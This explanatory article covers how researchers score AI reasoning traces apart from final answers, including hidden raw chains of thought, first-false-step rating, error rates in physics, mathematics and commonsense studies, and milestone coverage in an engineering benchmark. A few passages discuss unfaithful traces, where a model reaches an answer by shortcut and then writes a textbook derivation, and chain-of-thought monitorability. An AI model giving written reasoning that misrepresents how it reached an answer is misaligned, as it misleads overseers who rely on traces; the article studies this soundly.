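# Scoring the reasoning of AI systems as well as their answers, with senior experts as raters

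## Reasoning traces, final answers and why they are scored separately

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text one small unit (a token) at a time. In 2022 researchers noticed that these models did better on simple logic and arithmetic problems when the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers then trained models to do this unprompted, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. These "reasoning models" may generate tens of thousands of tokens before answering a hard question. Evaluators can judge the answer, the steps before it, or both.

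A reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought, consists of the written steps a model produces on the way to its answer. Answer accuracy is the share of questions on which the final answer is correct, whatever the reasoning. Trace quality is how good the written reasoning is by a stated standard, and evaluators score it separately from the answer. They need to state the standard because a trace can be good in one respect and poor in another. For example, all the arithmetic may be correct while half of the steps don't help reach the answer.

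Most published comparisons of models report answer accuracy alone. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point out that developers' announcements and technical reports do so even for tests whose descriptions include the word "reasoning". This is partly because a program can compare a number with an answer key instantly, while scoring a trace takes a reader who can follow it, and few people can do that in medicine, law or research mathematics.

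### Three texts that share a name

Researchers use "trace" for three different texts. The raw trace is everything the model generated before its answer. A provider's summary is a shorter text, based on the raw trace, that the company shows instead. A worked solution is the explanation the model includes in its visible reply when a user asks for the steps.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, gives an example in which a model answers a question about the capital of France with one sentence naming Paris. The summary of the model's reasoning is longer than the answer and describes a plan to keep the reply brief, perhaps with a hint of the city's charm. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning tokens but charges for them. In a sample usage record from the same guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens.

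In 2026 the public cannot read the raw traces of the leading commercial models. OpenAI has withheld them since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries" of the raw thoughts. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a guide to its Claude 4 models, says that they return a summary to prevent misuse. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic's interface leaves out the thinking text unless the programmer asks for a summary. People can read the raw traces of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how people who host the company's open-weight models can pass the raw trace on to users, which OpenAI does not do for the models it hosts itself.

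A few outsiders can see raw traces. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that developers shared them with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, under agreed terms during a pilot risk assessment. Google DeepMind has said that it may grant such access where a specific safety question justifies it. Davies and Bearman want developers to extend access to other qualified parties, such as governments and accredited researchers, but they accept that the companies have real reasons for caution. Competitors could train models on raw traces, and a raw trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the final reply leaves out.

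Even insiders can confuse a model's chain of thought with a summary of it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought. OpenAI had actually released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

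This limits what an outside rater can score. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, evaluates only the model's written assessment. OpenAI never exposes the raw traces of the models in that study, and the summaries are often empty and at best condensed versions that may misrepresent the original, so the researchers found nothing there that they could score reliably. Unless a developer has granted special access, an expert who grades the reasoning of a leading closed model is nearly always grading a worked solution.

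### Right answers, wrong answers and what lies behind them

A schoolchild is asked how long a pump that adds 20 litres a minute will take to fill a 240-litre tank that is already a quarter full. A quarter of 240 is 60, so the tank needs another 180 litres. Dividing 180 by 20 gives 9, so the answer is nine minutes.

Suppose a model writes, "A quarter of 240 is 80. 240 minus 80 is 180. 180 divided by 20 is 9, so the pump needs nine minutes." The first step overstates the water in the tank by 20 litres. The subtraction then gives a result 20 litres too high, and the two errors cancel. A program that checks only the answer marks it correct. A reader who checks the steps finds the first false step, meaning the earliest step that states a false claim as true, in the first line. There is no reason the errors would cancel again for a tank of another size.

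Answer and reasoning can combine in four ways, all of which the tank problem can produce.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 60 litres in the tank, 180 missing, 9 minutes | 60 litres in the tank, 180 missing, then a slip in the division: 8 minutes |
| Faulty reasoning | 80 litres in the tank, "180" missing, 9 minutes | The water already in the tank overlooked, 240 divided by 20: 12 minutes |

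In arithmetic, a trace whose every step is true, including the last, cannot end in a false answer. The table's cell for sound traces with wrong answers therefore holds traces that are mostly sound, and whether they deserve much credit depends on the standard. Under a strict rule that fails a trace for one false step, they get none, while a teacher giving marks for method would give them most of the points. Flawless traces can also appear there when the answer key is wrong. Nwadike and colleagues cite audits of well-known tests in which correcting ambiguous questions and faulty keys changed models' scores and sometimes their ranking.

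Besides making errors that cancel out, a model can reach a right answer without sound reasoning by guessing, memorisation or a shortcut. A blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options is right a quarter of the time. A model may also have memorised the item. Nwadike and colleagues give an example from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, which asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who had never met the term "appeal to ignorance" could hardly derive it. A shortcut is a surface cue that happens to point to the right option. In another of their examples, a boy wants to go where the people are, and a model can pick the correct choice, "populated areas", just by associating "people" with "populated".

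Training data can turn a real reasoning test into one of these weaker ones. If the data included the test questions or close copies of them, the model can recall the answers. Exposure to many questions of the same type has a milder effect. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school maths problems of a certain kind with one that has seen ten thousand and may need little more than muscle memory to solve the next. A correct answer from either model gets the same score.

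### What evaluators look for in a step

Evaluators long used overlapping and inconsistent criteria for judging reasoning steps. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys the field and sorts the criteria into four groups: factuality, validity, coherence and utility.

A step is factual if reliable sources support what it states. For example, a step fails if it gives Einstein's birth year as 1789 when a document supplied with the question gives 1879. Factuality also covers background knowledge that the question does not supply, which is harder to check when it is common sense that nobody has written down.

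A step is valid if it contains no logical error. Some researchers require that the step follow from earlier ones, others only that it not contradict them. In mathematics, the usual test is whether the calculation is correct, so "240 minus 80 is 180" is invalid even if the final answer is correct.

A step is coherent if the earlier steps contain what a reader needs to follow it. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a trace that adds 42 to 16 without any earlier explanation of where the 42 came from, which a reader cannot follow even if the number is right. They regard coherence as more subjective than the other criteria, and mention a statement about parts and wholes in a science dataset that one group of annotators marked as a necessary step and another as unnecessary.

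Utility is how much a step contributes to reaching the correct answer. In the Game of 24, the player must make 24 out of four given numbers. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful because it can lead to a solution: 12 − 6 = 6, and 6 × 4 = 24. A correct sum that leads to no solution would be valid but useless. Researchers often estimate utility by having a model continue from the step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. This method is inexpensive because it needs only the answer key, but it makes the step's score depend on the final answer when the two were supposed to be independent, so a false step scores well if the model usually recovers from it.

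None of the four criteria measures faithfulness, which is whether the written trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the field and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They call it faithful when it shows the intermediate information that the model relied on. A trace can be valid but unfaithful, as when a model reaches its answer by a shortcut and then writes a correct textbook derivation, or faithful but invalid, as when a model makes two cancelling errors and writes both down. An expert can judge validity from the text alone, but testing faithfulness requires an intervention, such as altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. Such tests have given good reason to doubt that traces are faithful.

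The terms are not yet standard. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) scores reasoning from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality, using "faithfulness" where Lee and Hockenmaier use "validity". Two papers that both report "faithfulness" may therefore have measured different things.

### Where the separate score came from

Researchers had already counted faulty traces behind right answers when Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. The paper made a broad comparison of training methods to find out whether it is better to train a model on correct answers alone or on correct steps as well. It used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with whole-number answers, and its main measures were final-answer error and trace error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer.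 Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contains at least one incorrect step.

Trace error was measured only on solutions with correct final answers, because anyone with an answer key can discard the others, but the key doesn't catch faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. Human annotators compared each model solution with a reference solution, a worked solution known to be good, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or would have to be undone to reach the correct solution.

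Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained only on final answers with one trained on full worked solutions. Their final-answer error rates were almost the same, 23.5% and 22.3%, so scoring answers alone would have missed the difference in their trace error rates, 19.8% and 11.4%. The trace figures are rough because they rest on 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both raters must see an error and 31.7% if one is enough. Uesato and colleagues still saw the same general trend across the ten models they rated.

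One trace from the model trained on answers shows such a failure. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly multiplies 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2 to get 12, but it also writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day". A rater who checked only the arithmetic would pass this trace and miss the errors in its sentences.

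OpenAI used the method on a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which had people label the steps of model solutions to problems from MATH, a harder collection. Labelers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, for example technically valid but subtly misleading. The dataset, PRM800K, holds 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For training, the researchers used the labels only up to the first incorrect step.

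Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model, a program that scores solutions, to estimate the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so ten steps at 98% each give about 82%. They trained a second reward model on final answers alone, then used each model to pick the best of many candidate solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the solutions picked by the step-trained model were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the other model. They suggest this is partly because checking only final answers rewards solutions that reach the correct result by incorrect reasoning. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found little difference in final answers between the two kinds of training. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, far more labels and harder problems, any of which could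 explain the different result.

PRM800K is a poor guide to how often models reason badly, because the team deliberately showed labellers solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer. They chose these solutions because the reward model would learn most from them.

### Does the trace matter if the answer can be checked?

Nwadike and colleagues make the fullest recent case for judging the process. They define reasoning as a search in which a system starts from a question *x* and moves through a series of states, *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁) and so on, choosing each operation based on the state it has just reached. It stops at the first state *s*ₖ that passes a test, *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) = 1. Harder questions need more steps, and nobody can fix the number in advance. But a language model computes each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot carry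 out a search of unlimited length within that pass. It can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back in. On this argument, the trace is the natural place to look for reasoning. It is also easier for outsiders to examine, since they can seldom inspect a leading model's internal states.

The argument supports the need for intermediate steps more strongly than it supports the claim that the words in them describe the model's reasoning. Models have sometimes solved problems with strings of dots in place of words, so a trace may help a model reach an answer without describing how. Nwadike and colleagues accept that traces can be unfaithful and want researchers to measure and reduce the problem. They rank mechanical checks, such as recomputing the arithmetic or running a proof through a proof checker, as the strongest evidence, and treat judgement by rubric,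 a written list of criteria for each score, as a weaker fallback.

The opposing view is that a model whose answers pass a complete check, such as running the code it writes, needs no further examination. In Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, offered a comparison with AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. Nobody knows what associations AlphaFold relies on, she said, but they seem to work. Bubeck finds it more productive to discuss what models can do than to explain their successes away. Uesato and colleagues had already conceded much of this in 2022, when they wrote that final-answer error is a fairly complete measure of performance where users can validate final answers quickly and reliably.

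For a single question with a complete check, a correct answer seems to be enough. If people want only the nine minutes, the cancelling errors did no harm. But in a proof the written steps are the result, so checking the answer means checking a worked solution line by line, and only the raw trace behind it can be ignored. In teaching, the pupil needs the steps more than the number. Mitchell replies that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust a system, including in fields where no check exists. Lightman and colleagues likewise expected easy checks to become rarer as problems grew more complex. A doctor weighing a diagnosis or a judge reading a legal argument has no answer key when deciding, and has to rely on the written reasoning.

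## Finding the first false step

The rater reads the question, judges the numbered steps of the trace in order, and writes down the number of the first false one. If no step is false, the rater records the trace as clean.

Someone has to divide the trace into steps before a rater can find the first false one. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had the models number their own steps, with one logical operation in each. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, worked with solutions that models had laid out freely. Some had a paragraph break after every short remark, while others packed several operations into one paragraph. The researchers had another model put the breaks in sensible places without changing the wording, and discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process.

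In one of their examples, the task is to find the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° equals cos 568°. The model correctly writes that the cosine repeats every 360° and subtracts 360 from 568 to get 208. In the third step it writes that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two have opposite signs. It uses this to turn 208° into −28°, correctly writes that cos(−28°) = cos 28°, and answers 28. The right answer is 152. The rater marks the third step as the first false one and stops there, even though the fourth step is true and the answer follows from it.

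### Rules for hard cases

Yeadon and colleagues count a step as false if it misstates the problem, gets the physics or mathematics wrong, or misdescribes an earlier part of the trace. They also wrote rules for some cases this definition doesn't clearly settle.

Solvers often try an approach, find that it doesn't work and drop it. This exploration does not count as an error, but a false claim made along the way does. A trace is still clean if the solver applies conservation of energy correctly and then abandons the idea, but if the solver applies it incorrectly, the rater marks that step, even if nothing later depends on it. Exploration caused the most disagreement when the raters discussed their pilot study.

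Raters do not count an omitted proof or a plausible but unsupported claim as an error. If a trace skips a derivation and the next step is wrong, the rater marks the next step. Irrelevant remarks count as errors only if they are false. A false claim counts even if a later step corrects it.

Other teams define errors differently. Zheng and colleagues count a missing condition or justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity, which makes sense in mathematics, where justifying a step may be most of the work. In *ReTraceQA*, a study of commonsense questions, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) count unverifiable claims as errors along with false ones, but ignore clumsy grammar and repetition.

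Some schemes also have raters classify the error. Molfese and colleagues have raters check for three kinds in a fixed order, so that each error gets only one label. Raters check first whether the model misread the question, then whether it stated a false or unverifiable fact, and finally whether it drew a bad inference from correct facts. For example, a trace might correctly state that salt lowers the freezing point of water but conclude that this makes it easier for ice to form. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), which extends first-error marking to science and logic questions, annotators also write down the cause of the error so that others can check their judgement. Yeadon and colleagues tried error types and a coherence rating in their pilot but dropped both. About 92% of the coherence ratings were identical, so they carried almost no information.

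### Why raters mark the first false step and not the worst one

Yeadon and colleagues gave their raters an example problem in which a body starts falling from a height *R*. Step 2 of the solution puts the height at 2*R*, and the solution uses 2*R* from then on. Step 7 contains a separate mistake about a displacement. The first false step is step 2, even though the mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer.

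The most damaging step is step 7, but to know that, a rater would have to work out what the answer would have been with each mistake corrected. That means solving the problem again, perhaps more than once. The rater can see that step 2 is false just by looking at the question.

Steps after the first error are also hard to judge. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a step that calculates *x* = 2 when the correct value is 3. Suppose the next step is *x*² = 4. It follows from the previous step but is false for this problem, so one rater could reasonably call it correct and another incorrect. Raters avoid this ambiguity if they stop at the first error.

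The first false step can be hard to find. Raters who agree that a reasoning trace contains an error often disagree about which step it is in.

### Physics solutions by three frontier models

Yeadon and colleagues applied these rules to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were leading models when the team generated the solutions. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions chosen to be hard for AI systems. The team started with the 228 questions on physics and related fields and removed those with images, which left 178. They then removed those without an exact answer, because a guess is more likely to succeed on them, which left 144. Finally, they checked the rest by hand and removed questions that needed no multi-step reasoning, such as those that only tested recall. That left 99, of which nine went into the pilot.

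Another 11 questions were removed during labelling because they were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, could only be solved by assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The official answer used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chose it would be marked wrong even if its reasoning was sound. The final set had 79 questions and 237 solutions, one from each model per question.

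Sixteen of the 99 questions that the team reviewed closely had an official answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. The researchers reported these to the exam's organisers and used corrected answers for 14 of the 79 questions they kept. With the original key, a solution that reproduced a faulty answer would have counted as right. Molfese and colleagues, who worked with commonsense questions, discarded 358 of their 2,779 items, or 13%, because the question was ambiguous or badly worded or the official answer was wrong.

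Physicists and AI models then separately labelled the physics solutions. Each label recorded whether the final answer was correct and which step, if any, was the first false one. The physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions because the team lacked the resources to cover the rest. The AI models labelled all 237 in five rounds. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 argued against it and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 then labelled the solution independently, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing the whole exchange.

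The lead author combined the two sets of labels and settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, consulting two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The lead author set the final label for 42 of the 237 solutions.

| Outcome | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Right answer, no false step | 130 |
| Right answer, at least one false step | 24 |
| Wrong answer | 83 |
| Total | 237 |

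The models therefore got 154 answers right (65%), and 24 of those 154 solutions, or 15.6%, contained a false claim.

Most of the 24 errors did little harm. In eight cases the model corrected the error or made it in a line of thought that it later dropped. In one solution, for example, the model stated that a quantity in quantum theory was 1, calculated several steps later that it was *d*, and used the correct value from then on. Seven errors were in side remarks, such as a wrong description of a wave's phase when the question was only about its amplitude. Seven more were numerical or algebraic mistakes that did not change the requested result. In one of these, the same extra factor appeared in both halves of a calculation, and the two copies multiplied to 1.

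Only two solutions reached the right answer through a faulty argument. One question, about a model of a violin, asked which group of parameters changes when the player puts a mute on the bridge, and whether the last one in the group goes up or down. The AI model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but the last parameter was a resonance frequency, which the mute's extra mass also lowers. The other question asked how many values in a physical spectrum lie below 14. The AI model counted three, arguing that every value except zero occurs exactly twice. The two values it took to be equal are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still correct.

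Of the 154 right answers, 15.6% came with at least one false claim, and 2 (1.3%) came without a valid argument. The first figure mostly measures how careful the models are in what they write down, and the second how often they reached the right answer by luck.

Both figures are rough. With 24 cases among 154, sampling error alone would allow a true rate between about 11% and 22%. The lead author settled the label in 16 of the 24. The team also had the correct answers while labelling, and they concede that this could make subtle errors in right-answer solutions easier to miss. The real share may therefore be higher. They built the collection mainly to test how automated graders react when shown true and false answers, and the 83 wrong solutions mattered more for that purpose.

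### Rates in other fields and languages

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, collected 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems from 12 open-weight models of the Qwen and Llama families. Their raters had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an exam before starting. The raters still hesitated over competition problems they weren't sure how to solve, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three raters judged each solution, and the team added a fourth or fifth if the first three didn't agree. They discarded about 30% of solutions because no three raters agreed.

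An answer key would pass any solution with the right answer, but some of these solutions contained a false step. The share was 3.5% for the school word problems of GSM8K and 18.8% for MATH, the harder collection that OpenAI used for its step labels. For olympiad-level problems, it was 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets.

Molfese and colleagues studied small models, with no more than ten billion parameters. Three of the researchers labelled 2,421 traces from seven such models on four sets of commonsense questions. Depending on the set, 14.7% to 24.0% of cases combined a right answer with flawed reasoning. The paper describes this figure in one place as a share of all responses and in another as a share of the flawed traces, so it can't be compared exactly with the 15.6% for physics.

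False or unverifiable facts were the most common error, making up 42% to 63% of the total. For instance, one model ruled out a bowling alley as the typical place to throw a ball at pins. Molfese and colleagues also rescored the seven models on the full question sets, using an automated grader that accepted a correct answer only if the reasoning was also sound. Average accuracy fell from 68.3% to 49.7%. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 23.4%, and the best model's fell from 81.0% to 67.5%.

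In *Beg to Differ*, a study at Meta, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested instead whether a model's reasoning supports its answer. They used about 65,000 reasoning traces in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean, written by six open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions. They translated the traces into English, cut off the final answers, and had an automated grader infer from the remaining text which option the model had chosen. If the grader inferred a different option, the trace counted as a mismatch.

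This test and the search for false steps catch different faults. A trace that calls Mars the biggest planet and answers "Mars" passes this test despite the false step, because the reasoning supports the answer. One Korean trace about the share of people living in poorer countries gives a vague argument that the share must be considerable and ends with the suggestion "40% or 55%". It would be hard to find a false step in that trace, but its reasoning doesn't support either figure over the other.

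Mismatches were rare when the final answer was right, at about 0.6% to 2.7% in five of the languages and 6.3% to 8.9% in Korean. When the answer was wrong, they ranged from 3.4% to 28.1%. Ovalle and colleagues conclude that models reason less coherently in languages that don't use the Latin script. Hindi and Arabic do have higher overall mismatch rates than English for all six models, but the Korean figure is somewhat suspect. Most of it comes from world history, where 44% to 51% of right answers counted as mismatches for every model. In the other subjects the Korean rate is mostly below 5%. The models also answered the Korean world history questions about as well as those in most other subjects. A fault in the test items, such as answer options in a different order in the two languages, would produce this pattern more readily than bad reasoning about world history in Korean. The grader is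 another weak point, since the researchers compared it with human consensus on only 24 items and it picked the same option on 15.

| Study | Questions | Models | What counts as a fault | Rate among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | School to olympiad mathematics | 12 open-weight models | False step or missing justification | 3.5% to 51.8% |
| Molfese and colleagues | Commonsense | 7 small models | Misreading, false or unverifiable claim, bad inference | 14.7% to 24.0% (base unclear) |
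| Yeadon and colleagues | Very hard physics | 3 frontier models | Any false claim | 15.6% |
| Ovalle and colleagues | General knowledge in six languages | 6 open-weight models | Reasoning does not support the answer | 0.6% to 2.7%; Korean 6.3% to 8.9% |

### Why the rates differ so much

Difficulty has the clearest effect. In the mathematics study, which used the same rules for every set of problems, the rate rose with difficulty for all the models. Longer solutions are part of the reason, because each step is another chance to go wrong. But the average solution grew only from about five steps to about eight, which is too little to explain a rise from 3.5% to 51.8%. Guessing is another likely reason, since many olympiad problems ask for a number that a solver can guess from a few small cases without proving anything. A rater who counts missing justifications would reject such a solution even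 when the guess matches the answer key.

Molfese and colleagues found that smaller models more often combined a right answer with flawed reasoning. But Zheng and colleagues found no model notably worse than the others. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 51.8% is weak evidence of how today's best models would do on the same problems.

The definition of an error may matter more than either. In the physics data, counting only errors that undermine the argument, instead of all false claims, cuts the rate from 15.6% to 1.3% with the same solutions and the same raters. Uesato and colleagues' trace error rate also depended heavily on whether one rater or both had to see an error for it to count. Nobody has applied the physics rules to the olympiad solutions, or the mathematics rules to the physics ones, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 15.6% and 51.8% comes from the models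 and how much from the rules.

The form of the question also affects the rate. The highest rate in the commonsense study, 24.0%, came from the only set of yes-or-no questions, where a model with a worthless argument still has an even chance of being right. The mathematics raters agreed more readily on clean solutions than on faulty ones, so discarding the 30% of solutions on which they did not agree probably made the published rates somewhat too low.

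### What the method misses

A trace can contain no false claims and still be poor reasoning. A model might solve a problem by trying forty cases when one line of algebra would do, and if it gets all forty right, the trace has no errors. The rules for the physics solutions don't count true but irrelevant remarks as errors, so a trace with several pointless calculations gets the same mark as a direct solution. A physicist would notice the difference immediately but has no way to record it.

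The method can even give a higher score to a trace that attempts less. If each step has a 1% chance of containing a false claim, a solution of ten steps has about a 10% chance of at least one, and a solution of a hundred steps about 63%. A model that checks its work and considers alternatives writes more steps, so its solution is more likely to contain a false claim. In the physics study, a model that made a mistake and corrected it got the same mark as one that left the mistake in place.

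These labels leave out everything after the first error. One solution might copy a number wrongly in step 2 and then reason correctly for ten steps, while another makes the same slip and then misapplies a law of physics in every step that follows. Both get a 2, though a teacher would give the first most of the marks and the second hardly any. Nor can anyone use the labels to count how many errors a model makes or to tell whether it tends to recover from them.

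Omissions are the hardest problem to fix. A solution that leaves out the decisive part of a proof contains no false sentence, so it passes under the physics rules. It would fail under the mathematics rules, but the rater would then have to pick a step to mark as wrong when the error is something missing. The rater must also know what a complete solution would have contained, which can't be learned from the trace.

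## Comparing a trace with how experts solved the problem

A rater who has an expert solution can see what a trace leaves out as well as what it gets wrong. When a problem has one right answer, evaluators count how many of the expert solution's intermediate results appear in the trace. When experts disagree about the answer, evaluators compare the model's judgement with the range of judgements from a panel.

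### Engineering problems with known intermediate results

Experts would take too long to write a separate solution for each of thousands of questions, so Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *ENGTRACE*, had them write programs, called templates, that produce the questions and solutions together. The latest version of the benchmark, from October 2026, has 150 templates, with 30 each for chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering.

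A template picks realistic numbers, puts them into a question, and computes the answer along with every intermediate result. One template produces questions about how long a set of pumps will run on average before the system fails. If three pumps are in series, the system stops when any one of them fails, so the template adds the three failure rates and inverts the sum. If two identical pumps are in parallel, it adds the expected time until the first failure and the expected remaining life of the other pump. For pumps that last 2,000 hours on average, the total is 1,000 + 2,000 = 3,000 hours. This is one of 92 templates, out of 150, that can produce questions needing different reasoning.

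A mistake in a template would recur in every question it produces. The researchers first ran each template 500 times and had a program recheck the printed calculations. Three language models then reviewed the code and some sample questions. Finally, three experts in each branch reviewed its 30 templates, mixed with four that contained deliberate errors. In one of these, a formula for stress in soil added the water pressure instead of subtracting it. The experts solved one question from each template by hand before they saw the solution.

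Every expert rejected all four spoiled templates. Most of the experts in a branch also rejected 15 of the 147 templates that had passed the language models' review, so the models' review could not replace the experts' review. It took six rounds of revision for all three experts to approve every template.

A milestone is an intermediate result that the reference solution passes through. In EngTrace, the milestones are the values that the template computes and the reference solution states, except those already given in the question. They usually include the final answer. Coverage is the share of milestones that a response reaches:

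*coverage* = *milestones reached* ÷ *all milestones*

A program searches the response for each milestone's value and accepts a match within 0.5%, allowing for common unit conversions such as a factor of 1,000. It ignores the name of the quantity, the unit written beside it and the order of the steps. A language model then classifies each milestone the program could not find as reached, not needed or missing. Of these labels, only "reached" earns credit. Depending on the model under test, 11% to 24% of milestones go to this second stage.

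The final answer gets a separate score of 1 if it is right, 0.5 if only part of it is right, and 0 if it is wrong. An arithmetic check recalculates the calculations shown in the response. If a response gives 0.92979 to the power of 2/3 as 0.95300, the check flags it because the correct result is 0.95263. It would accept 0.9526, which is correctly rounded.

### One answer, scored step by step

One question asks for the viscosity of sulphur hexafluoride gas at a temperature *T* of 430 K and supplies the formula:

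*μ* = 2.6693 × 10⁻⁶ × √(*MT*) ÷ (*σ*²*Ω*)

The question also gives the molar mass *M* (146.06 grams per mole), the molecule's diameter *σ* (5.128 ångströms) and a correction factor *Ω* (1.1895). The model Qwen3-235B answered 6.762 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds, about three times the correct value.

| Milestone | Reference value | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *M* × *T* | 62,805.8 | Reached (stated as 62.8058) |
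| *σ*² | 26.2964 | Reached |
| Denominator, *σ*²*Ω* | 31.28 | Reached |
| Numerator | 0.00066896 | Missing |
| Viscosity | 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ | Missing |
| Energy parameter of the gas | 222.1 | Not needed |
| Reduced temperature | 1.9361 | Not needed |

The response reached three of the seven milestones, so its coverage is 3/7, or 0.43. Its final answer scores 0.

The error is fairly clear from the printed numbers. The model converted grams to kilograms and ångströms to metres, but the constant in the formula only works with grams and ångströms. With the converted values, its last division should have given 6.763 × 10¹³, an absurd viscosity for a gas, but it wrote 6.762 × 10⁻⁵. The arithmetic check flagged that line.

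The example also shows two weaknesses of the score. First, the program credited *M* × *T* because 62.8058 is correct apart from a factor of 1,000, although that factor was part of the mistake. Second, a solver needs the last two milestones only to look up *Ω*, which the question already gives, so a flawless solution could leave them out and score 5/7, or 0.71.

### What the solutions of eleven models contained

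Gull and colleagues gave eleven models 15 questions from each template, 2,250 in all. They scored the worked solutions in the visible responses, not the raw traces.

| Model | Answer accuracy (half credit for partly right answers) | Milestone coverage | Right answers with an arithmetic flag | Calculations checked per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 89.9% | 0.6% | 3.3 |
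| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 92.2% | 14.3% | 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 91.2% | 0.7% | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.2% | 91.2% | 1.9% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 89.2% | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 96.9% | 89.7% | 5.8% | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 1.8% | 5.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.2% | 88.4% | 9.9% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.7% | 88.1% | 6.9% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 89.2% | 23.2% | 10.2 |
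| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 81.2% | 14.7% | 3.8 |

Only three of the ten pairs among the top five models differ in final-answer accuracy by more than chance would explain. The researchers argue that the derivations reveal differences that the answers miss, but milestone coverage gives little support for this. Across all eleven models, 36 of the 55 pairs differ in answer accuracy. Only 15 pairs differ in coverage, and all 15 also differ in answer accuracy.

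The arithmetic flags are better evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 have almost the same answer accuracy, but 0.6% of DeepSeek's right answers contain a flagged calculation, compared with 14.3% of Claude's. The figure for Qwen3-235B is 23.2%. Of the 189 flags that an expert ruled on, 171 were real slips. Models that show more arithmetic have more chances to be flagged, which explains part of Qwen's high rate. It can't explain why GPT-5.4 mini's rate is about twelve times DeepSeek's, because both models had an average of 3.3 calculations checked per response.

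Coverage is more useful for wrong answers. Wrong answers from the four weakest models still contain 46% to 59% of the milestones. To check how many matches were coincidences, the researchers compared the same responses with the milestones of a different question from the same template, and at most 17.5% matched.

Some wrong answers reach every milestone, including a quarter of those from Qwen3-235B. This can happen because a milestone counts if a value within 0.5% of it appears anywhere in the response, while the final answer has to pass a stricter test. Some questions even specify how many digits to give.

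Experts also read 137 wrong answers from four of the models and attributed 87 of them mainly to calculation slips. They identified errors in the set-up or the physics in about 8% of their readings on easy problems and about a third on harder ones.

### Why high coverage does not prove sound reasoning

Gull and colleagues warn that coverage measures how much of the reference route a response states, not whether its reasoning is sound. Their example is a problem about water flowing in a channel. The hydraulic radius of a channel is the area of the flow divided by the length of the wetted edge. The researchers took a correct solution and changed the rule to edge divided by area, but left the calculation, 6.48 ÷ 7.5 = 0.864, as it was. All the milestones still matched. A lecturer marking the solution would notice that the rule is upside down, but a check that compares only numbers would miss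 it.

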